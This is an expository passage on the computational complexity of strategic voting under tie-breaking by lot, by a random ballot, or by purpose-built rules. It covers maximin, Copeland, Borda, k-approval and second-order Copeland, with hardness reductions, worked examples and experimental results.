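| x, y and z (honest) | w, x, y, z | 4½ |

The method adds x, then adds y because 6 is more than 5, and stops before z because 2 is less than 5⅓. The manipulator should therefore give the third approval to a candidate who cannot win. Under a fixed order that puts x first, the honest ballot would already have elected x.

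The swaps never need to be undone. In each group of candidates with equal fixed scores, any ballot that keeps the top score at T must tie at least as many candidates as the base ballot does. Otherwise, some points would go to a candidate with a higher fixed score, who would then pass T. The base ballot also picks the candidates with the highest utility from each group. If another candidate is later worth adding but no swap is available, everyone who holds the required number of points is already in the tied set. They all have the same fixed score as that candidate and at least as high a utility, so replacing one of them would not help.

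Under Borda, the manipulator never needs more than one of these swaps. The method adds a candidate to the tie only if its utility is above the average. If that candidate joined the tie from any place but first, the manipulator could have ranked it first and made it win alone, which would be worth more than the tie. Therefore, only the candidate in first place can be worth adding. Under k-approval, k candidates can receive the maximum number of points, so several additions can be worthwhile, as in the example.

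The Bucklin rule is also computationally easy to manipulate when ties are broken by lot. In the simplified version studied by Obraztsova and Elkind, every candidate with a majority in the deciding round wins. Their algorithm tries every deciding round and every number of winners among the candidates who first come within one vote of a majority in that round. For each combination, it picks the candidates with the highest utility. If a candidate came within one vote of a majority in an earlier round, the manipulator can add it to the winners only by ranking it in the place that matches the deciding round, since any higher rank would end the count too soon. Only one candidate can hold that place, so the algorithm only has to consider the best such candidate.

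### From caps to the number of tied rivals

Under a fixed tie-breaking order, the manipulator only has to keep every rival's score within its cap. When the winner is drawn by lot, the number of rivals who reach their caps exactly also matters. If the caps are set so that ties count as success, and r rivals reach them exactly, p wins with probability 1/(r + 1). To make p certain to win, the manipulator must use the lower caps that apply when ties go against p. If the target probability is between a bare chance and certainty, the manipulator must limit how many rivals reach the higher caps exactly.

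With general utilities, it also matters which candidates tie. In the 3-approval election, adding y to the tie helps the manipulator but adding z does not, although y and z have the same score. Under a scoring rule, a single swap can add one candidate to the tie without changing the scores of the others in it. Under maximin and Copeland, whether one candidate gains a point depends on where the manipulator ranks several others.

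### Maximin when only p has value

A candidate y is a *worst opponent* of x if x gets its lowest support, and therefore its maximin score, in the contest against y. A candidate may have several worst opponents. One more ballot adds a point to x's score only if it ranks x above all of them, so the manipulator need only rank one of them above x to stop x from gaining.

Suppose the manipulator cares only about p, whose fixed score is k. Ranking p first brings p to k + 1. What the manipulator needs to do about each rival depends on the rival's fixed score:

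- A rival with k + 2 or more beats p whatever the manipulator does.
- A rival with k + 1 ties with p if it does not gain a point, and beats p if it does.
- A rival with k ties with p only if it gains a point.
- A rival with less than k is harmless.

The manipulator aims to stop every rival with a score of k + 1 from gaining, and as many of those with a score of k as possible. Obraztsova and colleagues draw a directed graph with an arrow to each candidate from each of its worst opponents. After placing p, their procedure repeatedly fills the next position on the ballot with a candidate who is harmless or who already has a worst opponent ranked above them.

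If the procedure gets stuck, every remaining candidate has all its worst opponents among the remaining candidates, so following the arrows backwards must lead around a cycle. If the manipulator ranks the cycle's members in the direction of the arrows, each except the first has a worst opponent directly above it, so only the first can gain. The procedure therefore merges the cycle into a single point on the graph and continues.

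If a merged group has no worst opponents outside itself, whichever member comes first must gain a point. If some member has score k, the procedure puts that member first, which adds one candidate to the tie. If every member has score k + 1, p cannot win.

In an example from Obraztsova's thesis, p is tied with five rivals. Rivals c, d and f form a cycle in which each one's worst opponent is another of the three, and a and b each have a worst opponent in the cycle. With the ballot p > c > d > f > a > b, only p and c gain a point, so p wins with probability 1/2. No ballot does better, because whichever of c, d and f is ranked highest gains a point.

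### Maximin when only one candidate is unwanted

A manipulator who wants anyone but w to win has a utility of 0 for w and 1 for everyone else. If w is certain to be among the winners and r others tie with it, the expected utility is r/(r + 1), so the manipulator should bring as many candidates as possible into the tie. Obraztsova and Elkind prove that this problem is NP-complete by a reduction from *feedback vertex set*, the problem of deciding whether deleting at most t vertices from a directed graph can remove all its directed cycles.

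Each vertex of the graph becomes a candidate, and w is added as one more. The number n of fixed ballots is even. If the graph has an arrow from a to b, then n/2 + 1 fixed ballots rank a above b. If there is no arrow between them, they tie. Each vertex candidate with an incoming arrow ties with w, and every other vertex candidate loses to w by two votes. So w has a score of n/2, and every other candidate has n/2 − 1.

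We can get such ballots with a construction that David McGarvey published in 1953. For each contest where a should beat b, it adds two ballots that both rank a above b and disagree about every other pair.

The manipulator cannot stop w from winning or tying, because the others start one point behind and can gain at most one. But ranking w last keeps its score at n/2. A vertex candidate then ties with w if and only if the manipulator ranks it above every candidate with an arrow to it.

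If deleting t vertices leaves no cycle, we can order the remaining s − t vertices so that all arrows between them point from later vertices to earlier ones. The manipulator ranks these candidates first, in that order, then the deleted ones, then w. Each of the first s − t candidates is above all its worst opponents, so all of them tie with w. The expected utility is at least

(s − t)/(s − t + 1).

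Conversely, suppose a ballot achieves this value. Then at least s − t vertex candidates tie with w, and each of them is ranked above every candidate with an arrow to it. All arrows between these candidates therefore point up the ballot, so they cannot form a cycle. Deleting the other vertices solves the original problem.

The smallest interesting case is a cycle of three, with arrows from a to b, b to c and c to a. The fixed ballots rank these candidates a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, each once with w last and once with w first. These six ballots give w a score of 3 and the others 2 each. If the manipulator votes a > b > c > w, only a ties with w, and w loses with probability 1/2. If the manipulator votes c > b > a > w, both b and c tie with w, and w loses with probability 2/3. The three cannot all tie with w, because the manipulator would have to rank each above the next around the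 cycle. With s = 3 and t = 1, the threshold is also 2/3.

If ties were broken by a fixed order with w at the bottom, either ballot would have defeated w. Drawing lots makes the problem hard because each additional tied candidate helps the manipulator, and these candidates compete for places on the ballot.

The reduction needs a graph without arrows in both directions between the same two vertices, since a and b cannot both win their contest. Obraztsova shows that this restriction does not make the problem easier. Putting a new vertex in the middle of every arrow removes all cycles of length two without changing how many vertices we have to delete.

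### Copeland and independent sets

For the Copeland rule, Obraztsova and Elkind reduce from *independent set*, the problem of deciding whether an undirected graph has t vertices with no edge between any two of them. Each of the graph's s vertices becomes a candidate. The election also has a candidate w and 4s + 1 filler candidates whose scores are too low to matter.

In the fixed ballots, two vertex candidates tie their contest if an edge joins them. Every other contest has a margin too large for one ballot to change. Candidate w has 4s + 1 certain wins. A vertex candidate with d edges has 4s + 1 − d certain wins and d tied contests, so it matches w's total only if the manipulator ranks it above all its neighbours.

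Two neighbours cannot each be ranked above the other, so the vertex candidates who tie with w always form an independent set. Conversely, the manipulator can make all members of any independent set tie with w by ranking them first. If vertex candidates have a utility of 1 and everyone else has 0, the manipulator can reach an expected utility of t/(t + 1) if and only if the graph has an independent set of size t.

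Suppose the graph has three vertices x, y and z, with edges from x to y and from y to z. Ranking y first brings only y into the tie and gives an expected utility of 1/2. Ranking x and z above y brings both x and z into the tie, which raises the expected utility to 2/3.

The result holds for every value of α, the number of points for a tied contest, because the manipulator's ballot makes the number of voters odd and so leaves no tied contests in the final count. In the three-candidate coalition problem, by contrast, whether manipulation was hard depended on α.

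Even approximating the best result can be hard. In the election above, a simple method comes within a factor of two, because bringing a single vertex candidate into the tie gets the manipulator 1/2 and no ballot can be worth more than 1. Obraztsova and Elkind report that they can strengthen the proof by adding many worthless candidates who are certain to tie for first place. With N of these, a ballot that brings in r vertex candidates is worth r/(r + N), which is almost proportional to r when N is large. Then no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best result unless P = NP. Obraztsova and Elkind leave the corresponding question for maximin open.

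The proof assumes a manipulator who values all the vertex candidates, so it does not cover one who cares only about p. If the graph is connected and p is one of its vertices, such a manipulator can rank p first and then place every other vertex candidate below one of its neighbours. Only p then ties with w, so p wins with probability 1/2. *Ties Matter: Complexity of Manipulation when Tie-Breaking with a Random Vote* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) lists the problem of deciding whether p can win with a given probability as NP-hard for Copeland. That entry relies on the 2011 result, and the reduction in this proof does not establish it alone.

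### Why the lot inherits hardness from both standard goals

Obraztsova and Elkind show that if the co-winner problem is hard for a voting correspondence, the threshold question is also hard when ties are broken by lot. Aziz and colleagues show the same for the sole-winner problem. Both proofs give candidate p a utility of 1 and every other candidate 0, and they differ only in the threshold.

For the co-winner goal, the threshold is q = 1/m, where m is the number of candidates. If p is in the tied set, it wins with probability at least 1/m, because at most m candidates can tie. Otherwise, it wins with probability 0. A ballot therefore meets the threshold if and only if it makes p a co-winner.

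For the sole-winner goal, set q = 1. A lot elects p with certainty if and only if nobody ties with p.

The same idea works for a fixed order with p in the middle. The candidate p gets a utility of m + 1, every rival below p in the order gets m, and every rival above p gets 0. The threshold is m + 1/m. If the tied set S contains p and no rival from above it, the average utility is m + 1/|S|, which meets the threshold. If S does not contain p, the average is at most m. If p ties with a rival from above it, the 0 brings the average below m. With four candidates, the utilities are 5, 4 and 0, and the threshold is 4¼. An efficient algorithm for manipulation when the winner is chosen by lot would therefore also solve the manipulation problem efficiently for every fixed order.

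The reverse does not hold, as maximin and Copeland show. Obraztsova compares a fixed order and a lot for a single manipulator:

| Voting rule | Fixed order | Uniform lot |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, Bucklin, plurality with runoff | Easy | Easy |
| Maximin, only p has value | Easy | Easy |
| Maximin, any utilities | Easy | NP-hard |
| Copeland | Easy | NP-hard |
| STV, ranked pairs | NP-hard | NP-hard |

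The entries for STV and ranked pairs with tie-breaking by lot follow from the co-winner result. Aziz and colleagues show that neither inheritance result holds in general if a randomly drawn ballot breaks the tie instead.

### Maximin with a few valued candidates

Manipulating Maximin is easy when only one candidate has value and hard when all but one do. In *Manipulation with Randomized Tie-Breaking under Maximin*, Zuckerman and Rosenschein (2012) study the cases in between, where k candidates have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. Their algorithm takes time proportional to k! × k² + (n + m)m² for n voters and m candidates, so it is practical when k is small, even if the election is large.

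Among the k valued candidates, only those with the highest fixed score matter. The algorithm puts them at the top of the ballot and uses the graph procedure to arrange everyone else so that as few worthless candidates as possible reach the tie. It then tries every order of the top group and keeps the one in which the most members gain a point. It can order the two groups separately because reordering the top group does not affect anyone below it. There are at most 120 orders to try for k = 5, but there can be more than a trillion for k = 15.

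The algorithm does not need to try these orders if two members of the top group, x and y, are worst opponents of each other. Each one's maximin score is then its number of supporters in the contest between them. Their scores are equal, so each has exactly half the fixed ballots. Every member of the group has this same score, so none can have less than half against any other, and all contests within the group are tied. Each member is therefore a worst opponent of all the others. Only the member at the top of the ballot can gain a point, and it makes no difference which member that is.

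### Coalitions and the lot

A single manipulator is a coalition of size one, so the hardness results for maximin and Copeland extend to coalitions. Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind (2012) note this in an expanded version of the 2011 paper that also covers committee elections, and add that the easiness results do not extend as readily. For Borda, they cannot extend unless P = NP. There is an efficient method for one manipulator, but the problem for two is NP-hard under both standard goals, and therefore also when ties are broken by lot. In the tight Borda elections that contain only p and the rivals from the list, p can at best tie with everyone, so even a successful coalition gives it only a 1/m chance of winning.

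If the number of candidates is fixed, breaking ties by lot does not make manipulation computationally hard for an unweighted coalition whose members share the same utilities. The coalition can still try every combination of rankings and choose the one with the highest expected utility.

With weighted voters, the complexity can depend on the probability of winning that the coalition wants. In three-candidate Copeland with α strictly between 0 and 1, for example, the co-winner problem is NP-complete and the sole-winner problem is easy. The coalition's preferred candidate p shares first place with exactly one rival only if p beats one rival and ties the other. Every other tie for first place that includes p is a three-way tie.

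A coalition that wants p to win with a probability above 1/3 needs p to beat at least one rival and not lose to the other. Its members should all rank p first and the same rival last, so the problem is easy. If a probability of 1/3 is enough, a three-way tie also counts as success, and the coalition may have to divide its weight exactly in half to get one. This is the same as the co-winner problem, so it is NP-complete for every positive threshold up to 1/3.

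In the weighted veto election with doubled weights, by contrast, p never ties with a rival, so it wins with probability 1 or 0. The problem is therefore equally hard for every positive threshold.

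## Breaking ties with a randomly drawn ballot

Under random-ballot tie-breaking, the organisers draw one submitted ballot uniformly at random and elect the tied candidate it ranks highest. A tied candidate's chance of winning therefore depends on how many voters prefer it to all the others in the tie, whereas a uniform lot gives every tied candidate the same chance. For Borda, Bucklin and some approval rules, a single manipulator's problem is NP-hard with random-ballot tie-breaking but easy with a uniform lot.

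Suppose half the voters in a Borda election vote a > b > c and the other half vote c > b > a, so that all three candidates tie. Drawing lots elects each with probability 1/3. Drawing a random ballot elects a or c with probability 1/2 each and never elects b, whom nobody ranks first. *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice* (Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, 2015) points out that, in general, a tied candidate's chance of winning under this rule is proportional to the number of voters who rank it above all the other tied candidates. The paper proposes a different scheme, which changes the weight of each vote by a tiny random amount and recounts. That scheme would not elect b here either, because b's score is always halfway between those of a and c.

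### Why draw a ballot instead of a name

Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recommended breaking ties with a random ballot because of how it treats *clones*, candidates so similar that no voter ranks anyone else between them. Suppose a and b tie, and five voters prefer each. If a clone of b joins the tie, choosing the winner by lot raises the chance that b or the clone wins from 1/2 to 2/3. Tideman objected that this "would reward the nomination of clones". With a random ballot the chance stays at 1/2, because the same five voters rank both clones above a.

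Drawing a ballot at random protects only the tie-break. At twelve, Tideman won an election for class treasurer by nominating his rival's best friend, who split the rival's vote. The result was 13 to 12 to 11, so there was no tie to break. Under ranked pairs, Tideman's voting rule, one voter's ranking can also settle ties during the count. Zavist and Tideman (1989) proved in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* that this makes the rule fully independent of clones.

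According to *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024), Markus Schulze also suggests drawing a ballot, or a sequence of ballots, to order the candidates his method leaves tied. The October 2026 version of Schulze (2018), *The Schulze Method of Voting*, counts more than 200 organisations that use the method, with over four million members. Not all of them draw ballots to break ties. Aziz and colleagues name Debian as a user of random-ballot tie-breaking, but Debian's constitution lets "the elector with the casting vote" choose among the remaining options.

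Aziz and colleagues add that breaking ties with a random ballot discourages insincere voting. If a voter ranks a compromise candidate above their favourite and the two tie, the draw may pick that voter's ballot and elect the compromise candidate.

### Why it matters which rivals tie

As when ties are broken by lot, the question is whether the manipulator can cast a ballot that gives p at least a given chance of winning. If p ties for first, this chance is the share of all n ballots, including the manipulator's, that rank p above every rival tied with it.

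When a tie is broken by lot, p has a 1/3 chance of winning against any two rivals. When it is broken by a random ballot, two rivals who block p on the same ten ballots reduce its chance no more than one of them would alone, while two who block p on separate sets of ten ballots reduce it twice as much. The caps still determine which rivals can tie with p, but if the manipulator cannot avoid a tie with several rivals, it must find a group whose blocked ballots overlap as much as possible.

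### The k-approval reduction

The *Hall-set* problem involves finding the same kind of overlap. Given a number z and a graph whose edges all run between two separate sets of vertices, X and Y, the task is to decide whether X contains z vertices that together have fewer than z neighbours in Y.

Gaspers, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Be Strict in Local Search!*, proved this hard by a reduction from *clique*, the problem of finding h vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other. Every edge of the original graph becomes a vertex in X, and its neighbours in Y are its two endpoints plus some extra vertices that all the edges share. For h = 4 there is one extra vertex and z is 6. Four vertices that are all joined have six edges between them, and these have only 4 + 1 = 5 neighbours. Any other six edges have at least five endpoints, so at least six neighbours. (Gaspers, Kim and colleagues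 allow Hall sets smaller than z, but in this construction no smaller set qualifies.)

Aziz and colleagues turn a Hall-set instance into a k-approval election in which each vertex in X is a rival and each vertex in Y is a fixed ballot. On the ballot for y, the neighbours of y come before p and the other members of X come after it. Further ballots arrange the scores so that:

- a candidate w is one point ahead of p and of every rival in X;
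- |X| − z + 1 other candidates have no chance of winning;
- k is |X| + 2.

The manipulator has to approve p, so that p ties with w, and must not approve w, because w would then win alone. The manipulator can give at most |X| − z + 1 approvals to the hopeless candidates. The remaining approvals, at least z of them, must go to rivals in X, each of whom then joins the tie.

The smallest useful example has rivals a, b and c and two vertices in Y. The first vertex is joined to a and b, the second to c, and z is 2. The rule is 5-approval, and d and e are the hopeless candidates.

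| Fixed ballot | Approved, in order | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, p, c, w | d, e |
| 2 | c, p, a, b, w | d, e |
| 3 | w, a, b, c, d | p, e |
| 4 | w, b, c, d, p | a, e |
| 5 | w, a, c, d, p | b, e |
| 6 | w, a, b, d, p | c, e |

Here, before the manipulator votes, w has 6 points; a, b, c and p have 5 each; d has 4; and e has none. The manipulator ranks p first and also approves d, e and two of a, b and c. Those two then tie with w and p on 6 points.

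| Rivals approved | Ballots that elect p | Chance with a random ballot | Chance with a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Ballot 2 and the manipulator's | 2/7 | 1/4 |
| a and c | The manipulator's | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| b and c | The manipulator's | 1/7 | 1/4 |

Rivals a and b share their only neighbour, so they form a Hall set and block p on the same ballot from Y. If ties are broken by lot, the three choices are equally good.

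In the general construction, w blocks p on all |X| + 1 of the further ballots. The manipulator's own ballot elects p, and so does the ballot of every vertex in Y with no neighbour among the approved rivals. If the approved rivals have N neighbours in total, p's chance is therefore

(1 + |Y| − N) / (|X| + |Y| + 2).

The chance is at least (|Y| − z + 2)/(|X| + |Y| + 2) exactly when N is at most z − 1. If the manipulator approves more than z rivals and still meets this threshold, any z of those rivals form a Hall set, because they cannot have more neighbours than all the approved rivals together.

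The proof applies only when k grows with the size of the election. When k is fixed, the manipulator can try every choice of k − 1 candidates to approve alongside p. There are only 171 choices with 20 candidates and k = 3, but about 69 billion with 40 candidates and k = 20.

For Bucklin, Aziz and colleagues also sketch a reduction from the Hall-set problem, in which the manipulator again has to bring at least z rivals into the tie with p. If a Hall set exists, p wins on all but z of the ballots, so the manipulator's problem can be hard even when p is a strong favourite.

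### The Borda reduction

Under Borda, the manipulator cannot freely choose how many rivals to help, because each place on the ballot is worth a different number of points. The proof uses this to force a series of two-way choices. It reduces from *minimum satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies at most a given number of clauses. Each clause here joins two parts with "or", and each part is a variable or its negation.

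Each of the v variables becomes two rivals, x for the variable and x̄ for its negation. There are also two dangerous candidates, w₁ and w₂, and a dummy d. After ranking p first, the manipulator faces these caps:

| Candidates | Cap for each | Points they must receive |
|---|---|---|
| w₂ | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ | 1 | 1 |
| First variable and its negation | 3 | 2 and 3, in either order |
| Second variable and its negation | 5 | 4 and 5, in either order |
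| Variable i and its negation | 2i + 1 | 2i and 2i + 1, in either order |
| d | Ample | 2v + 2 |

The four candidates with the lowest caps can only take the last four places, the next pair must take the two places above them, and so on up the ballot. In each pair, the rival that gets more points reaches its cap and ties with p, and the other finishes one point behind. The manipulator therefore chooses which rival in each pair ties with p, and these choices encode an assignment.

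Each clause has a fixed ballot that ranks its two parts first and p third. If the assignment satisfies the clause, at least one of those parts is in the tie and blocks p. Otherwise, the ballot elects p. The other fixed ballots set the scores, and each ranks w₁ or w₂ above p. Both w₁ and w₂ are always in the tie, so these ballots never elect p. They come in pairs like those of Davies and colleagues, except that each ballot now ranks one of w₁ and w₂ first and the other last.

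So p wins on the ballots of the unsatisfied clauses and on the manipulator's own. Take the clauses "x or y" and "x or not y", with x as the first variable. If x is in the tie, both clause ballots are lost. If the manipulator votes

p > d > y > ȳ > x̄ > x > w₁ > w₂,

then y and x̄ tie with p, the second clause is unsatisfied, and two ballots elect p instead of one.

Every successful ballot in this election produces a tie of exactly v + 3 candidates. If the tie were broken by lot, p would win with probability 1/(v + 3) whichever rivals the manipulator chose, so the choice that makes the problem hard would have no effect.

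### When hardness carries over from the standard goals

Breaking ties by lot inherits hardness from both standard goals, but breaking them with a random ballot does not always do so. This is because p can tie for first place and have no chance of winning, or tie and be certain to win. In the opening example, b was among the tied winners but had no chance of being elected. Under 2-approval, if every voter ranks a first and b second, the two tie but a is certain to win.

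Aziz and colleagues demonstrate the gap with an artificial voting rule. It elects a alone, unless every ballot ranks a first and b would win an STV election among the remaining candidates, in which case a and b tie. Deciding whether b can get into the tie is as hard as manipulating STV. But a random ballot always elects a, so a manipulator has nothing to compute. Another of their artificial rules is easy to manipulate for both standard goals but NP-hard to manipulate with a random ballot. A third is hard with a lot and easy with a random ballot, because the candidate who might join the tie is last on every ballot. So neither kind of draw is always harder to manipulate.

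A condition on p's place in the fixed ballots restores the connection:

- If at least one ballot ranks p first, p has a chance of at least 1/n whenever it ties. A threshold of 1/n then asks the co-winner question.
- If at least one ballot ranks p last, p cannot be certain to win when it shares first place. A threshold of 1 then asks the sole-winner question.

The known hardness proof for STV already has fixed ballots with p first, so it carries over unchanged. For ranked pairs, Aziz and colleagues add two ballots, one with p first and one in the reverse order, with p last. The two cancel out in every pairwise contest, so they don't change the result.

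### Which rules become hard

| Voting rule | Uniform lot | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto, k-approval with fixed k | Easy | Easy |
| Plurality with runoff | Easy | Easy |
| k-approval with unbounded k | Easy | NP-hard |
| Borda, Bucklin | Easy | NP-hard |
| STV, ranked pairs | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Maximin | Easy if only p has value | Open |
| Copeland | NP-hard if several candidates have value | Open |

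In the easy cases, the manipulator has few ballots to consider. Under plurality, the best ballot puts p first. Under veto, the manipulator puts p first and tries each rival in last place. Under plurality with runoff, p needs to reach the second round with an opponent it can beat, and the manipulator may have to rank that opponent first to get the opponent there. The algorithm tries each possible opponent x and considers only ballots that begin p > x or x > p.

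In 2013, Aziz and colleagues called Copeland and maximin the most pressing open cases, and both still appear to be open. Both rules are easy for a single manipulator under each of the standard goals, so those goals cannot be the source of any hardness. For maximin, the graph procedure used when ties are broken by lot minimises the number of tied rivals, which is the wrong quantity when some rivals block more ballots than others. Choosing which member of a cycle gains a point also resembles the choice between x and x̄ in the Borda proof, so a similar hardness proof seems plausible.

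### How much protection a random ballot gives

To test whether these results matter in practice, Aziz and colleagues generated Borda elections with one manipulator, 3 to 128 candidates and 1 to 129 voters. They drew 1,000 elections for each of 105 combinations of sizes under each of four models of how people vote, and searched for the manipulator's best ballot by brute force. The search exceeded its one-hour limit in only 7 of 420,000 elections.

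| Model | Elections with several co-winners | p's average chance, ties go to p | Lot | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture: every ranking equally likely | 3.9% | 35.6% | 33.3% | 33.5% |
| Impartial anonymous culture: every distribution of rankings equally likely | 3.3% | 34.2% | 32.3% | 32.4% |
| Single-peaked ballots | 2.4% | 32.6% | 31.1% | 31.2% |
| Urn: the second ballot has a 50% chance of copying the first | 2.2% | 28.0% | 26.6% | 26.7% |

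The manipulator does one or two percentage points worse when ties are broken by lot or by a randomly drawn ballot than when they are broken in p's favour. On average, the manipulator does very slightly better with a random ballot than with a lot, perhaps because the manipulator's own ballot is in the draw.

The computational barrier to manipulation also looks weak. In 98.7% of the elections with several co-winners, the manipulator's best ballot when ties were broken by lot was also the best when they were broken by a randomly drawn ballot. A manipulator could therefore run the efficient algorithm for ties broken by lot instead of solving the harder problem. By the paper's counts, this would have given a different ballot in only 156 of 420,000 elections.

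These figures come from random models, and seven of the fifteen electorate sizes had at most nine voters, so they are weak evidence of how often large real elections tie. Freeman and colleagues point out that even an unlikely tie can determine how strategic voters vote, because such voters consider only the cases where their vote changes the result. But the experiment suggests that even in those cases, a voter's best vote is usually the same under both draws. Aziz and colleagues call their findings mixed and say that drawing a random ballot may protect some closely contested elections.

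The two draws also behave alike when every voter is strategic, at least under plurality. In *Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014) studied voters who abstain if their vote would make no difference, and looked for stable sets of ballots, which no single voter would want to change. Unless all the voters have the same favourite, the stable sets are the same whether ties are broken by lot or by a random ballot. When a stable set produces a tie, everyone votes for one of the tied candidates and those candidates have equal numbers of votes, so a random ballot gives each the same chance as a lot would. Deciding whether a stable set exists is NP-complete with either draw and easy with a fixed order.

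## Tie-breaking rules that are hard to plan for

A tie-breaking rule can make manipulation NP-hard without involving chance, even if anyone could apply the rule in minutes once the votes are in. One example comes from chess tournaments. Researchers have constructed others to find out which voting rules become hard to manipulate under some tie-breaking rule.

### Second-order Copeland

*Second-order Copeland* breaks a tie under the Copeland rule by electing the tied candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total Copeland score. Bartholdi and colleagues report that the international and US chess federations use this rule or minor variants. In the US version for round-robin tournaments, a player also receives half the score of each opponent they drew with. Menton and Singh (2011), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, list the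 National Football League as another user.

Suppose a beats b and c, b beats c and d, and d beats a. The manipulator's ballot will decide the contest between c and d.

| Winner of the open contest | Copeland scores of a, b, c and d | Tie-break scores |
|---|---|---|
| c | 2, 2, 1, 1 | a 3, b 2 |
| d | 2, 2, 0, 2 | a 2, b 2, d 2 |

Candidate a wins the tie-break if the manipulator ranks c above d, but three candidates tie on both scores if the manipulator ranks d above c. Candidate a's own results are the same either way, and so is the set of candidates below a on a ballot that ranks a first. The greedy algorithm does not work here because it requires a's score to stay the same too. Ranking p first can also hurt p, because each contest p wins adds a point to the tie-break score of every rival that has beaten p.

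A tie-break that depends on the ballots can still be easy to plan for. If Copeland ties went to the candidate with the higher Borda score, the greedy algorithm would still work, because both scores meet its conditions. By contrast, Conitzer and Sandholm note in *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* that the hardness of manipulating second-order Copeland comes entirely from its tie-breaking rule.

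### From a logic formula to a tournament

The hardness proof reduces from *3-SAT*. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each joining three *literals* (variables or their negations). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Bartholdi and colleagues use a version, still NP-complete, in which each variable appears in exactly four clauses.

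Each clause and each literal becomes a candidate. The election also has the target p, a balancing candidate and many fillers. The fixed ballots leave each variable tied with its negation and decide all the remaining contests by two votes. The manipulator's one ballot can therefore decide only the tied contests, and it can decide each of them separately because no candidate is in more than one tied contest.

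The fillers and the balancing candidate arrange the scores so that:

- p and all the clause candidates tie for the highest Copeland score;
- each clause candidate beats the three literals in its clause and no other literals;
- before the open contests, each clause candidate is three points behind p in the tie-break.

A clause candidate gains three points and ties with p if all three of its literals beat their negations. We count a literal as true when it loses to its negation, so a clause candidate ties with p exactly when all its literals are false. Hence p wins alone if and only if the manipulator's ballot encodes an assignment that makes every clause true. For the clause "x or y or not z", the manipulator must rank x below its negation, y below its negation, or z above its negation. Ranking x below its negation stops the candidates for clauses that contain x from tying with p, but helps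 the candidates for clauses that contain "not x".

Menton and Singh count the winning literal as true, but it should be false. The reduction is still correct, because reversing every truth value turns one reading into the other.

The proof assumes that any tie left after the second-order scores goes against p. If it went to p, the answer would be yes for every formula, because a clause candidate can match p's score but not exceed it. We can fix this by having the balancing candidate beat one fewer filler. Of p and the clause candidates, only p beats the balancing candidate, so this change cuts p's lead from three points to two. A clause candidate with three false literals then scores higher than p, and the other clause candidates can at most tie with p.

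Bartholdi and colleagues point out that the open contests could be the last round of a chess tournament, since each player is in at most one. So when the title depends on tie-breaks, it can be hard for a team to work out which results in its remaining games would help it. But the tournaments in the proof are enormous. A formula with 40 clauses and 30 variables needs 1,302 candidates and about 1.7 million fixed ballots to produce the contests. With twelve players, the last round has only six games, so there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations of wins, draws and losses to check.

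### A rule that depends only on who is tied

Second-order Copeland uses the results of all the contests to break a tie. Obraztsova and colleagues showed that a simple tie-breaking rule, which depends only on the set of tied candidates, can also make manipulation hard. They constructed one that does so for Borda, maximin and Copeland.

The rule assigns roles to the candidates before anyone votes. For s variables, there is one candidate for each literal and one for each possible clause of three different literals. The other four candidates are p, a strong rival w, and two candidates d₁ and d₂ who fill places on the ballot. Three variables give six literals and 20 possible clauses, so there are 30 candidates in total.

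When several candidates tie, the rule works as follows:

1. Check that p is in the tie, along with exactly one of the two literals for each variable. If not, elect the tied candidate who comes first in a fixed order that has p last.
2. Otherwise, take the clauses in the tie as a formula and the literals in the tie as the true ones.
3. If this assignment makes every clause true, elect p. If not, use the fixed order.

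Checking a given assignment is easy, so the rule is easy to apply. The manipulator, however, has to find an assignment that works.

### How a Borda ballot chooses the assignment

One example is the formula with the two clauses "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or not z". With 30 candidates, first place is worth 29 points. The proof uses 870 fixed ballots to produce the scores below, where K is a large number.

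| Candidate | Fixed score | Points needed to finish on K + 30 | Place on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | K + 1 | 29 | 1st |
| x or its negation | K + 2 | 28 | 2nd |
| y or its negation | K + 3 | 27 | 3rd |
| z or its negation | K + 4 | 26 | 4th |
| Second clause | K + 28 | 2 | 28th |
| First clause | K + 29 | 1 | 29th |
| w | K + 30 | 0 | 30th |
| The other 18 clauses and d₁ | K | 30 | None |
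| d₂ | Far below K | More than 30 | None |

Since w already has K + 30 points, p can catch w only if the manipulator ranks p first and w last. The first clause can then receive at most 1 point without passing p. Since w is last, this clause must go second to last, where it gets exactly 1 point and joins the tie. The second clause must take the next place up for the same reason. No other clause can get the 30 points it would need to tie. The fixed ballots therefore ensure that the tied clauses form the right formula, and the manipulator cannot add or remove a clause.

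The manipulator's real choices are in places 2 to 4. The manipulator puts either x or its negation in second place to bring it into the tie, and does the same for y in third place and z in fourth. The other literal from each pair goes somewhere in the middle of the ballot and finishes below K + 30.

Suppose the manipulator ranks x, "not y" and z in these places. Both clauses are then true, and p wins. If the manipulator ranks x, y and z there instead, the second clause is false. The same number of candidates tie, but one of the two clause candidates wins under the fixed order. In general, p can win if and only if some assignment makes the formula true.

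In this election, the manipulator can easily keep every rival within its cap. The answer would be yes for every formula if ties went to p, and no for every formula if they went against p, because w always ties. With a uniform lot, the manipulator would keep all the literals out of the tie, giving p a 1/4 chance of winning. The problem is hard only because this tie-breaking rule makes p's victory depend on which literals tie.

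The same tie-breaking rule works for Copeland with every value of α. The contest between each variable and its negation is tied, and the manipulator sets the variable's truth value by ranking one above the other, as in the chess proof.

### When the manipulator can try every useful ballot

No simple tie-breaking rule that is easy to compute can make plurality hard for a single voter to manipulate. The tied set depends only on whom the voter ranks first, so there are just m ballots to try, one for each candidate. Veto is also easy to manipulate because only the candidate ranked last on the ballot matters.

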